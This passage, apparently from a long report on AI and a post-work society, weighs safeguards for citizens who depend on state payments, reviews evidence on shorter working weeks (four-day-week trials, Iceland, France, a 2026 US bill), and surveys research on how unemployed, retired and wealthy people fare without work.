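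Like a dependent wife, a citizen living on state payments would have to put up with more because leaving is so hard. In some ways the citizen's position would be worse. The citizen could leave only by emigrating, and a country that doesn't need workers has little reason to admit immigrants. If there were no jobs, the citizen also couldn't prepare to leave by finding one. But a wife usually has to deal with her husband alone, whereas millions of citizens can vote together. The analogy therefore helps explain how dependence limits someone's options, but it is a poor guide to how a government would treat its people.

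It also suggests ownership as a remedy, since a wife who owns half the house is safer than one who receives an allowance, even a generous one.

### Ownership, constitutions, assemblies and compute

Giving each citizen shares meant to be permanent could protect people better than a basic income. A government can let a basic income fall behind prices without announcing anything, but to take people's shares it has to act openly against millions of owners. Ownership still depends on the state to enforce it, however, and some governments have acted against owners on that scale. In late 2010 Hungary told about three million people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or lose future state pension rights, and about 97 per cent moved them.

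A constitutional right to a dividend would make the promise harder to break, since amending a constitution usually takes a large majority and a long time. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the governor's cut. A stronger clause would fix the payment as a share of the fund's earnings or of national output, so that a court could tell when the government had paid too little. Even then, the clause would protect the dividend only if officials obeyed the court, and having a constitution does not ensure that they will, as Equatorial Guinea shows.

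*Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The same reasoning applies to a constitutional dividend, which workers could demand while the state still needs their labour.

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several such assemblies to oversee AGI, with separate ones for safety, the economic transition and rights. Their members don't need campaign donations, which makes them harder for a rich AI company to influence. Assemblies can help people decide what they want, but they don't give people a new way to get it, because most only advise. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the law changed because parliament called a referendum and voters agreed. In France, the government dropped or weakened many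 of the proposals from its climate assembly.

Wide control of compute is the only one of these safeguards that would give people something to withhold. If thousands of towns and cooperatives ran the computers, a government would need their cooperation much as it now needs workers'. Drago and Laine want to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically relevant and prevents anyone from monopolising AGI. But a share in a distant data centre is only another legal claim, while small clusters of computers that people physically control would probably cost more to run. Spreading powerful AI widely would also give it to some people who want to do harm.

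Kulveit and colleagues would also require human oversight of important decisions and restrict what AI systems can own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more output a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. Countries that accept the limits could also fall behind those that don't. For example, human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an army that keeps them may lose to one that has replaced them.

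## Cutting the working week step by step

A country could move towards a leisure society by using its existing laws and unions to shorten the working week in steps, and could stop if a step went badly. Workers are in the best position to demand free time while employers still need them.

If the working week falls by 20 per cent, from 40 hours to 32, workers must produce 25 per cent more per hour to keep output the same, because 40 divided by 32 is 1.25. The required gain grows faster than the cut. Halving the week to 20 hours requires twice the original hourly output, and cutting it to 15 hours requires 2.67 times as much.

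If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year and workers take the whole gain as time, a 40-hour week falls to 32 hours in about 11 years and to 15 in about 50, but weekly pay doesn't rise. In the past, workers have taken only about a fifth of the gain as time. If hours fall faster than output per hour rises, somebody has to bear the cost through lower pay, lower profits, higher prices or higher taxes.

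### Laws, unions and individual requests

A law can cap weekly hours, as the European Union does at 48 including overtime, or it can require extra pay for long hours. The United States has taken the second approach since 1938. Congress first required extra pay for hours above 44 a week, then lowered the threshold to 40 by 1940.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to lower the weekly overtime threshold to 32 hours. Sataua (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* that employers could still schedule longer weeks but would owe overtime, and they couldn't cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. The bill would also require overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. Takano's office says its backers include the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

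Under the bill, a worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours would earn the same for 32, which raises her hourly rate from $25 to $31.25. If she still worked 40 hours, the extra eight at time and a half would cost her employer $375, for a weekly total of $1,375. The employer would have a good reason to move her to a four-day week, and also to look for a machine to do her work.

The bill would phase in the change over about four years. Output per hour would have to rise by 5.7 per cent a year to keep total output the same, nearly three times the 2 per cent in the earlier example.

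A "four-day week" does not always mean fewer hours. Since 2022, Belgium has let employees fit a 38-hour week into four days of nine and a half hours, according to *Alternative work arrangements*. These employees commute one day less each week but work the same number of hours.

Unions can shorten hours one industry at a time, so a car plant can cut its hours before a hospital does. In 2018 IG Metall won German metalworkers the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years, with less pay. Parents of young children, carers and shift workers could also swap a new bonus for eight days off. About 260,000 people applied to do so in the first year, evidently preferring time to money.

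The third way to shorten the week is to give individuals a right to work less. Since 2000, Dutch employees in firms with at least ten workers have been able to ask for shorter hours, and the employer can refuse only for serious business reasons. Pay falls in proportion, so the employer doesn't need the 25 per cent rise in output per hour. The average Dutch working week is about 32 hours, the shortest in the European Union, and more than four-fifths of working-age people have jobs.

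The law is only part of the explanation, because part-time work was already common in the Netherlands by the 1990s, largely among women who had entered paid work in the previous two decades. About six in ten employed women still work part-time, compared with about a quarter of men, and many earn smaller pensions as a result. A right to work fewer hours for less pay is also worth much more to a notary than to a cleaner who needs every hour's wages. Still, the Netherlands shows that a rich country can have an average working week of 32 hours without requiring everyone to work the same hours.

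### What the company trials measured

Most recent trials have tested shorter hours at full pay. In 2018 Andrew Barnes, who ran the New Zealand finance company Perpetual Guardian, offered his staff a 32-hour week for eight weeks if they got as much work done as before. They did, according to New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek*, so the company paid more per hour but the same amount for the work as a whole.

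In July 2025, the sociologists Wen Fan and Juliet Schor and their colleagues published the results of the largest trial of a four-day week so far in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six English-speaking countries. The companies spent about eight weeks preparing, mainly by cutting needless meetings and other wasted time, and then reduced hours for six months without reducing pay. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that employees were less burnt out, liked their jobs more and felt healthier mentally and physically. More than 90 per cent of the companies kept the arrangement.

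The researchers also surveyed 285 employees at companies that had not changed their hours, and saw no such improvements. Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* that people whose hours fell the most also saw the largest improvements. Both findings make it more likely that the shorter hours helped, and that the improvements were not just due to other changes that year.

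But the companies had volunteered, presumably because their managers thought the plan would work. Employees rated their own health and performance, and they knew good answers might help them keep their Fridays off. Well-being was still high after twelve months, but that is a short time compared with a career. Schor also advocates the policy, and argued for a 32-hour week before a Senate committee (Schor, 2025). Fan and her colleagues have themselves called for randomised trials.

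The trial did not measure companies' output, so evidence on that comes from elsewhere. Armitage and colleagues report that revenue held steady in a British trial in 2022, and that neither revenue nor profit changed significantly in a German trial in 2024. An English council maintained or improved its results on 22 of 24 performance measures, and 39 per cent fewer staff left, which helped save it £371,500 a year. These results are encouraging, but all come from employers that chose to take part.

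Hours also fell by less than the slogan suggests. The Fiji Times' *How we think about the future* reports that the average week in Fan and Schor's trial fell from 39 hours to just over 34. That is a cut of about 12 per cent, so output per hour had to rise by only about 14 per cent to keep total output the same.

Much of that rise probably came from cutting slack, such as pointless meetings. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, in which 45 per cent thought they could easily finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions. But a company can remove the same slack only once. Later cuts in hours have to come from machines, better methods or lower pay, and the trials provide little evidence about those.

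Some jobs have hardly any slack. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen studies of shorter hours at full pay, including one of a Swedish nursing home that cut its nurses' day from eight hours to six. After the change, 72 per cent of the nurses said they were in good health, compared with 60 per cent in a comparison group. But a home that makes this cut has to hire a third more nurses unless they can wash and feed residents a third faster.

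Every study in the review that looked at work-life balance found that it improved, but only 58 per cent of those that looked at general health found a benefit. Armitage and colleagues are now running a trial with sleep monitors and blood tests, so it will rely less on what people say about themselves. They plan to recruit at least 150 people, about half of whom will keep their old hours.

### Iceland's trials and what followed

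Iceland tested shorter hours before making a national change. In 2015 Reykjavík's city council cut the working week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 for 66 staff at two stressful offices, with no loss of pay. By 2019 the scheme and a smaller one run by the national government covered more than 2,500 people, including police officers, playschool staff and road crews. Haraldsson and Kellam (2021), in *Going Public*, call the trials a major success. Most workplaces provided the same service or a better one, and stress fell in the government offices that took part but not in the comparison offices.

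The Icelandic trials measured whether people actually worked fewer hours. At one Reykjavík office, the new schedule cut each person's hours by 20 a month, and overtime added back only three. But most workplaces had applied to join and had to explain how they would maintain their services, so they were no more typical than the volunteer companies. Alda, one of the two organisations that published the report on the trials, has campaigned for shorter hours since 2011.

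Unions then negotiated shorter hours across the country. 86 per cent of Icelandic workers either got a shorter week or gained the right to negotiate one, though newspapers often report that all of that 86 per cent got shorter hours. Public employees with daytime jobs were guaranteed a cut of 65 minutes a week, and workplaces could agree on as much as four hours. Shop workers got 35 minutes. Where services could not manage with fewer hours, the government hired more people, and extra healthcare staff cost it about $34 million a year.

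*On firmer ground* (Haraldsson, Kellam and Trickett, 2024) examines a survey from 2021 and 2022, after the agreements had taken effect. About half of workers had taken up an offer of shorter hours in the previous two years. The share was 71 per cent among national government employees, 21 per cent in hotels and hospitality, and 10 per cent in fishing and farming. Among people whose hours had fallen, 62 per cent were happier with their working time and 4 per cent were less happy.

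Icelanders' average working week has fallen by almost four hours since 2014, compared with at most one and a half hours in neighbouring countries. Haraldsson and colleagues warn against crediting the agreements with the whole fall, because Iceland changed how it measures hours in 2020 and the pandemic disrupted work at about the same time.

### France's 35-hour law

France passed two acts, in 1998 and 2000, that lowered the standard working week nationwide from 39 hours to 35, first in larger firms and later in small ones. As in the United States, the standard sets the point at which overtime begins but does not cap hours, and many full-time employees in France still work about 39 hours. The government also reduced employers' social contributions and let firms vary hours over the year, so a toy factory could run long weeks before Christmas and short ones in spring.

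Shorter hours did not clearly improve French workers' health. One study in Utzet and colleagues' review compared 11,255 employees of the state electricity and gas companies who moved to 35 hours with 352 who did not. Blue-collar workers rated their own health worse after the change. The comparison group was small, but the result is plausible, because workers who have to do the same job in fewer hours may well be more tired.

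Most of the evidence comes from smaller cuts than the American bill would make, and much smaller ones than Keynes imagined.

| Change | Weekly hours | Extra output per hour needed to keep output the same |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, guaranteed public-sector cut | 40 to about 39 | 3% |
| France, legal standard | 39 to 35 | 11% |
| Iceland, trials | 40 to 35 or 36 | 11–14% |
| Fan and Schor's trial | 39 to just over 34 | 14% |
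| Sanders and Takano's bill | 40 to 32 | 25% |
| Keynes's week | 40 to 15 | 167% |

### Whether shorter hours create jobs

French politicians promoted the 35-hour week mainly as a way to reduce unemployment. If a factory needs 4,000 hours of work a week, it can employ 100 people at 40 hours each or 125 at 32. On this reasoning, a shorter week gives existing workers more free time and creates jobs for unemployed people.

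Economists call this the "lump of labour" fallacy, because it treats the amount of work as a fixed lump to divide up. If the factory has to pay everyone a full week's wage for 32 hours, each hour costs 25 per cent more. It may then need fewer than 4,000 hours, either because it raises its prices and sells less or because it buys a machine. The factory also has to train each new employee, and the unemployed people nearby may not know the trade.

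French government statisticians credited the law with about 350,000 jobs by 2002. But the economy was growing quickly at the time, and the cut in social contributions would have encouraged hiring even without a shorter week.

Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The employment effects of working time reductions*, studied national reforms in France, Italy, Belgium, Portugal and Slovenia between 1995 and 2007. They compared industries where a reform affected many people with industries where it changed little because most people already worked short weeks. They found that hours fell and hourly pay rose in the more affected industries, but employment did not increase. Output per hour may have risen a little, but the effect was too uncertain to rely on. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, they add that experiments with volunteer companies may not establish how shorter hours affect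 employment.

This weakens the case for a shorter week as a way to create jobs, but it matters less if the goal is free time, since people worked fewer hours and earned more for each one.

Sharing work does save jobs when demand falls sharply but temporarily. In 2009, when German exports collapsed, firms put more than a million people on short hours and the state replaced part of their lost pay. Output fell by about 5 per cent, but unemployment hardly rose. The amount of work was close to fixed that year, and the subsidy kept hourly labour costs from rising. The objection to sharing work is much stronger in normal times, when firms can find new customers and weekly pay stays the same despite shorter hours.

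Someone who predicts that AI will leave most people without jobs is already assuming that the amount of work for humans will shrink, however many hours each person works. They therefore can't dismiss sharing the remaining work as a fallacy, though they can still object to the cost.

### The 2026 argument about AI and hours

In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026), the American economist Dean Baker doubts that AI will raise productivity as much as its promoters expect. But even if it does, he argues, mass unemployment need not follow, because a country can shorten its working year, as Germany has.

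Baker supposes that AI raises output per hour by a third within ten years, and says that 150 million Americans could then produce the same output in 1,200 hours each. The correct figure is 1,350, which is today's 1,800 hours divided by one and a third. Reaching 1,200 would require output per hour to rise by half. His conclusion still holds, because 1,350 hours is roughly a German working year, but it requires Americans to take the entire gain as free time.

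Schawbel, who has researched the four-day week for seven years and likes it, thinks companies will use AI to produce more rather than to shorten the working week. He points out that personal computers and the internet extended office work into the evening. He also quotes Mark Dixon, head of the office-space company IWG, who says businesses facing rising costs cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours.

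The Australian economist Greg Jericho expects firms to employ fewer people. In *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time* (Jericho, 2026), he argues that firms have spent so much on AI that they can recover the money only if it replaces employees rather than just helping them. He adds that Australian workers have been getting a smaller share of productivity gains. After 1991, output per hour rose by 56 per cent and real hourly pay by 42 per cent, whereas the two had grown almost equally in the previous twenty years.

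Baker could accept most of this. He says hours can fall and blames business interests for blocking cuts so far. Schawbel and Jericho say employers won't cut hours voluntarily. So they disagree less about economics than about whether workers and voters can make employers do it.

Schor's estimate lies between the two extremes. Sataua reports Schor's calculation that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million Americans, or 28 per cent of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Nearly three-quarters of workers would still have to wait longer or rely on gains from other sources.

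### Whether people who use AI work less

So far there is little sign that AI is shortening the working week. In a survey reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), professionals who used AI said it had cut their working hours by about 2.8 per cent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Administrative staff reported a cut of 1.9 per cent, and manual and service workers reported the smallest. These are people's own estimates, and time saved on a task does not always shorten the working day.

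*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that measured what people did on their computers. Regular users spent over three and a half hours less on email each week, but their time in meetings did not change. The paper also cites the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' hours or pay.

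Two other studies point slightly towards more work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compared occupations over three years. In those where exposure to AI had grown faster, the average week became about 12 minutes longer and the share of part-time workers fell. The week lengthened because the mix of jobs had shifted towards full-time posts, not because individual workers were staying later.

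At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), software developers were active on about one more day a month after they started using AI, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. According to the study, these figures overstate any change in hours, because AI helps developers finish more pieces of work and each one leaves a timestamp.

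None of the workers in these studies had a law or a union agreement that turned saved time into time off, so the studies are not a fair test of Baker's claim. They are better evidence for Schawbel's view of what happens when employers decide how saved time is used. Most of the data also come from workers who used weaker AI than people use now.

### When AI changes some jobs and not others

Even with a good law, sharing work is difficult if AI transforms some occupations and barely touches others. MustRead's *32 tunnin työviikko* (2026), a Finnish commentary on the 32-hour week, argues that for this reason shorter hours will not help much with AI's effects on work.

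In a hypothetical town, 100 translators and 100 nurses each work 40 hours a week. AI then halves the town's need for human translation, from 4,000 hours a week to 2,000, while the need for nursing stays at 4,000. The total is now 6,000 hours a week, or 30 for each of the 200 people.

But if the town adopts a 30-hour week, its translators supply 3,000 hours when it needs only 2,000, and its nurses supply 3,000 when it needs 4,000. A third of the translators have nothing to do, and the hospital is short of 33 nurses. The 30-hour week works only if 33 translators become nurses, which takes years of training and may not suit them.

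The town could instead let each occupation set its own week, with 20 hours for translators and 40 for nurses. Nobody would need to retrain, but someone would have to decide what the translators earn. If they keep their full pay, the nurses will want to know why they have to work twice as long for theirs. If their pay is halved, their new week is closer to a part-time job than to a shorter full-time one. Early retirement is another option. Alex Tabarrok, speaking to Lichtenberg, describes a longer retirement as one way to reduce work. The town could offer it to older translators and train the younger ones for other jobs.

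The American bill has a similar problem. It covers employees entitled to overtime pay, which excludes many salaried professionals and managers. Professionals report the largest time savings from AI, so the bill would miss many of the people whose work AI has shortened most. It would cover many nursing assistants and cooks, whose employers would need 25 per cent more output per hour with much less help from AI.

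## How people fare when they do not work

Many adults in a leisure society would have no job at all, rather than a shorter working week, and some, such as the redundant translators, might be in that position decades before everyone else. Researchers have spent almost a century studying people who lost a job, retired or came into enough money to stop working.

### The village that lost its factory

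Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, depended on a textile factory. Most of the factory closed in 1929, and the last few workshops closed in February 1930. Researchers from Vienna began studying the village in November 1931. According to *The Marienthal Study* by AGSO, an archive of Austrian sociology, they spent about 120 working days there and collected about thirty kilos of material. The team had a rule that nobody should go there only to observe, so they gave out second-hand clothes, taught pattern-cutting and arranged free medical care. This work also gave them access to people's kitchens.

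In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that unlimited free time was a "tragic gift" for unemployed men, although workers had fought hard for more leisure. Eighty-eight out of a hundred men wore no watch. The researchers timed people from behind a window and found that more than half of the men who kept walking moved at only two miles an hour. A 33-year-old man who had to account for his day hour by hour wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" for the late morning.

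A metalworker in Vienna who still had a job also filled in a time sheet. After his shift he talked to his wife, fetched the children from the playground and went to a political meeting. Jahoda and colleagues thought he used his free hours well because he had so few. A man with the whole day free can keep putting things off until the day is over.

The men also gave up pleasures that cost nothing. Lazarsfeld (1932) reported in *An unemployed village* that loans from the free library had fallen by half and that people left even free newspapers unread.

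The women of Marienthal had lost their factory jobs too, but Jahoda and colleagues called them "merely unpaid", because cooking, washing and mending still filled their days. They walked faster than the men and had no trouble keeping track of time. Many still wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night. One 29-year-old woman said this was "not only for the money", because she felt that a person alone between four walls isn't really alive.

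Money mattered a great deal, however. When the factory closed, a typical household's income fell to about a quarter of its former level. The researchers judged that 23 per cent of families were unbroken, still making plans and looking for work. Another 70 per cent were resigned, and 7 per cent had given up in despair or apathy. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult. Resigned families had 30, despairing ones 25 and apathetic ones 19. Five schillings could decide whether a family mended its children's shoes or kept the children at home. Part of the link may run from coping to income, since people who were coping better were also more likely to pick up casual work.

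The village was not representative of people in general. Sixty people had emigrated since 1930, most of them under forty and probably among the most energetic. It is also unclear how many villagers were unemployed. Lazarsfeld wrote that all but eighty people were without work, whereas AGSO reports unemployment among about half of the workers, in three-quarters of the families.

Some of the early shock wore off. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when its president said people thought they would starve, and ten in 1930.

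### Lost pay or the lost job

Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the Marienthal book, later turned its findings into a theory. She called pay the manifest benefit of a job, because it is the reason people give for having one. A job also has unintended benefits, which she called latent: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and shared purpose. A woman who stacks shelves does it for the wages, but the job also gets her up at six, provides colleagues to talk to and gives her an answer when strangers ask what she does. Jahoda thought most of the psychological harm of unemployment comes from losing these latent benefits. She accepted that hobbies and voluntary work offer some of them, but thought they seldom offer enough to replace a job.

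The psychologist David Fryer argued in 1986 that most of the harm of unemployment comes from the loss of income. Someone who doesn't know how she will pay next month's rent can't plan ahead and loses her sense of control over her life. The effects of poverty can also be mistaken for the loss of a latent benefit of work, such as social contact. A man who drops out of his football club may miss the company, but he may have left because he couldn't afford the subscription.

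In a leisure society, a decent basic income would prevent most of the harm of not working if Fryer was right, but if Jahoda was right, people would still be miserable.

Both were partly right. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people fall below employed people on each benefit, in standard deviations. A shortfall of 0.94 in status means that about 83 per cent of employed people report more status than the average unemployed person. The last column gives each benefit's weight, which is the difference in mental health, also in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on that benefit but alike on the other five.

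| Benefit | Shortfall of unemployed people | Shortfall of retired people | Weight for mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | none clear | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | none clear | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Money has the largest weight, as Fryer would expect, but each latent benefit has some weight of its own. Multiplying each shortfall by its weight and adding the results gives a rough estimate that unemployed people's mental health should be 0.46 standard deviations worse. Lost money accounts for a little under a third of this gap, lost status for about a quarter, and the other four benefits for the rest.

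The same sum for retired people is only 0.19. Most of them are content, even though overall they lack the latent benefits about as badly as unemployed people do. This need not count against Jahoda's theory, because they most lack social contact and regular activity, which have the smallest weights. They have also kept nearly all their status and report far less financial strain than the unemployed.

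These calculations treat correlations as causes. A woman may lack a sense of purpose because she is depressed, rather than the other way round. The figures for retired people also come from few studies, and all six benefits together account for only 19 per cent of the differences in mental health between people.

Full-time homemakers do not fit Jahoda's theory well, because Paul and colleagues found no clear difference between them and people with jobs on any of the benefits she attributes to employment. They suggest that many homemakers today are on parental leave and still get some status and purpose from the job they will return to. That may be true, but caring for a small child also gives parents a timetable and someone who needs them. Housework still structured the days of the women of Marienthal, who had no job to return to.

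### Bad years and ordinary days

Unemployed people rate their lives as a whole much lower than employed people do, and the gap widens the longer they are out of work. However, Chan and colleagues report some research in which the two groups' mood over an average day is about the same. Many people don't enjoy working, and someone without a job spends more of the day on pleasanter things. A man who goes fishing on a Tuesday instead of standing at a production line may enjoy the day more and still think that his life has gone wrong.

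Unemployment damages health. The best evidence comes from factory closures, in which healthy and unhealthy workers lose their jobs together, so poor health can't explain who became unemployed. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs in this way were 79 per cent more likely to die in that year than comparable people. An increase of that size would raise 2 deaths per 1,000 people to between 3 and 4. The risk was still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Deaths from suicide, alcohol-related disease and traffic accidents were among those that became more common.

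Denmark has generous unemployment benefits, so income support evidently does not prevent all of the harm of losing a job. But these benefits replace only part of a wage for a limited time, so they are less secure than a payment for life, and the Danes had lost pay as well as a job.

Being out of work may lower people's wellbeing even after they find work again. A recent American study found no lasting effect after people returned to work, but a German study that used the same methods found an effect that persisted for at least five years.

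### People who could afford to stop

Lottery winners are close to the opposite case, because they get money by chance and keep their jobs unless they decide to leave. According to Chan and colleagues, 85 to 89 per cent of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working.

The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars. At a 4 per cent return, that would bring in about $16,000 a year, which few Swedes could live on comfortably, so it is not surprising that the winners kept their jobs. In one of the American studies, winners who stayed at work had won an average of $5.2 million, which would bring in about $208,000 a year. A few very large jackpots may have raised that average, but many of these winners must have had enough to stop working.

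Lottery winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to how they saw themselves or if they already had a rewarding job. Older winners were more likely to retire. Many Swedish winners used the money to make their jobs easier to live with by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cutting their hours.

Over a lifetime, lottery winners give up earnings worth about 11 per cent of their winnings to have more free time. In the simple model of a worker choosing her hours, a lifelong payment worth 40 per cent of her income cut her hours by 22 per cent. She would therefore give up 55p of earnings for every pound she received, five times as much as the lottery winners do. So the model probably exaggerates how far people would cut their hours if they alone had the money. It may be closer to the truth if everyone had it and friends were free on the same days.

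### Retired people

Retired people live without jobs for decades, and more than 90 per cent of those in large American surveys say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70 per cent had little change in wellbeing. About 25 per cent declined and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved steadily, often because they had escaped a stressful or unhappy situation. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. But the study covered only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly.

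Retirement also seems to speed up the loss of memory and other mental abilities. People who retire early may already be in decline, so researchers have compared countries whose pension rules lead people to retire at different ages. They found that early retirement led to significantly lower mental ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. The usual explanation is that mental abilities decline when they aren't used, and a retired bookkeeper, for example, may do nothing else as demanding as keeping books. The decline is worse for men than for women.

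On average, retired people have a slightly weaker sense of purpose. But people who retire from low-status or physically hard jobs with little freedom often feel more purpose than before. A roofer with bad knees, for example, may have spent years waiting to do something he cares about.

### Choosing to stop

Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people say they had to stop working, for example because of illness, redundancy or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that their wellbeing falls much as unemployed people's does. Those who chose to retire are physically and mentally healthier, even when researchers compare people with similar incomes, jobs and previous health. These comparisons can't remove every difference, since someone who says they "had to" retire may already have been unhappy when they said it.

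This is hard to reconcile with the study that found no group in permanent decline, unless many of the people who had to retire eventually recovered. That would be consistent with the quarter whose decline was temporary.

Mothers show the same pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who had jobs mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

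A town with too many translators would therefore do better to offer them early retirement than to impose it. Even if the same people left on the same pension, they would probably be happier afterwards if they had accepted an offer. The offer would make little difference, though, if those who refused it would get a redundancy notice in six months.

### The norm to work

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger social expectation that able adults should have a job. Men also suffer more than women from losing a job. Living with a partner makes the drop in life satisfaction larger for unemployed men and smaller for unemployed women, perhaps because people still expect a man to provide.

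Some of the clearest evidence comes from people who go straight from unemployment into retirement. When unemployed Germans reach pension age, their income and daily routine hardly change, but they become significantly more satisfied with their lives. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant increase in state payments or social activities to explain the fall.

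Retirement probably relieves unemployed people of shame, because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. It also ends the search for work, which is unpleasant in itself. One man in Marienthal sent 130 applications in his first year without a job and received no replies. It is hard to tell from the evidence how much of the relief comes from each, but a society that no longer expected everyone to work would remove both the shame and the search.

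Unemployment also hurts less when other people are unemployed. A British study found that it did less psychological damage to people whose partner was also out of work, and to people in regions where many others of their own sex were unemployed, even though new jobs are harder to find in those regions. But people with jobs can become less happy when those around them lose theirs, perhaps because they fear losing their own.

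But living among other unemployed people does not protect physical health. Chan and colleagues note that losing a job raises the risk of death more where local unemployment is high. In Marienthal, joblessness was so common that it became an identity, and when the researchers asked men for their occupation, 52 per cent wrote "unemployed". Even so, most of the village was resigned rather than at ease, though Jahoda and colleagues suspected that despair would set in sooner, and at higher incomes, in places where some people still had jobs.

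### What a safety net does

Unemployment does less harm where people lose less money, as Fryer's view predicts. After factory closures during the recession that began in 2008, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Americans with savings coped better than those without, but savings made no such difference in Europe. Europeans may also think differently about work, so benefits may not explain the whole gap.

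Comparisons between US states avoid most of that problem, because the states share much of the same culture but pay different unemployment benefits. In states with more generous benefits, unemployment had a smaller effect on suicide and on how healthy people said they were.

### From these groups to a whole society

Unemployed people, lottery winners and pensioners all live in societies where most adults of working age have jobs, which affects how others see them and what they can do with a free day. Couples who retire together, for example, tend to do better than couples in which one partner keeps working. If most people had their days free, unemployed people would stand out less and have more company. They would probably feel less ashamed, and more lottery winners might leave their jobs.

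Attitudes could take a long time to change, however. In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The norm of working is likely to last longest if AI replaces some occupations and spares others, since translators who have lost their jobs will then live next door to nurses who still go to work every day. That period may last for decades, and the evidence on unemployed people, including the Danish deaths, applies almost directly to it.

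Pensioners are a poor guide to how young people would manage without work, because most pensioners have a career to look back on, whereas a 25-year-old who had never had a job would not. Students are closer in age, and Paul and colleagues found that they have only slightly less of the latent benefits of employment than employed people do. But a university sets timetables and deadlines much as an employer does, and most students expect their studies to lead to a job.

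The evidence on mental decline also comes from older people, so nobody knows whether a lifetime without paid work would impair younger people's mental abilities. If the "use it or lose it" explanation is right, the effect would depend on what they did instead, and someone who spent the years restoring clocks or learning Arabic would be at little risk.

A secure income would almost certainly still matter in a post-scarcity society, because its value does not depend on how others see people without jobs. Having a choice about whether to work would probably still matter too, since it makes a difference to both pensioners and mothers at home, whose lives are otherwise very different. But if machines did all the work, nobody could choose a job that an employer needed done, and no existing group shows how people would respond to that.

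The estimate based on Paul and colleagues' figures implies that a little over half of the shortfall in unemployed people's mental health would disappear if a generous social dividend replaced all their lost income and people without jobs were no longer looked down on. Most of the rest comes from a lack of time structure and shared purpose. A dividend would not supply these, and in Marienthal, living among other people with nothing to do did not supply them either.

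## Purpose, standing and useful roles outside employment

People can find a timetable and a shared purpose without a job, for example in a choir that rehearses every week for a concert. But rehearsals take only two hours a week, and most choir members have a job or used to have one. It is harder to say whether such activities could fill most of a person's time, especially if machines could do everything useful better than people.

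### What jobs offer besides pay

The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four things besides pay that people want from a job. Excellence means getting good at something, such as carpentry or diagnosis. Social contribution means doing something other people need. Community means working with others as rough equals, and recognition means having their respect. The list overlaps with Jahoda's latent benefits of employment, but it adds excellence, which a person can pursue alone, and leaves out the way a job structures the day.

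Each of these goods can exist without the others. A gravedigger does something society needs even if she has no colleagues and gets no thanks. The young Marx worked on difficult ideas in obscurity, unsure whether they would ever help anyone. Workers who make trivial ornaments may still enjoy each other's company.

Gheaus and Herzog think people look for goods such as excellence, community and social contribution in their jobs mainly because jobs take up so much of their time. Money can't buy these goods, and someone who works all day and looks after children in the evening has few other chances to find them. Shorter hours or a basic income would therefore make jobs less important. A woman with three free days a week could pursue excellence at the cello and find community at an allotment society. Social contribution would be harder to find outside work if machines already met everybody's needs.

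### The achievement gap

Lee Sedol won eighteen world titles at the board game Go, then lost 4–1 to the computer program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, fear that many workers will similarly lose opportunities for achievement.

"Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" judges an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person's own actions caused it, how much the person put into it, and whether they did it voluntarily. Automation can reduce all of these except voluntariness. A warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route may walk as far as before, but she no longer plans the route. People who design and direct machines keep more of the achievement, but there are few such jobs, and even AlphaGo's designers did not work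 out its winning moves.

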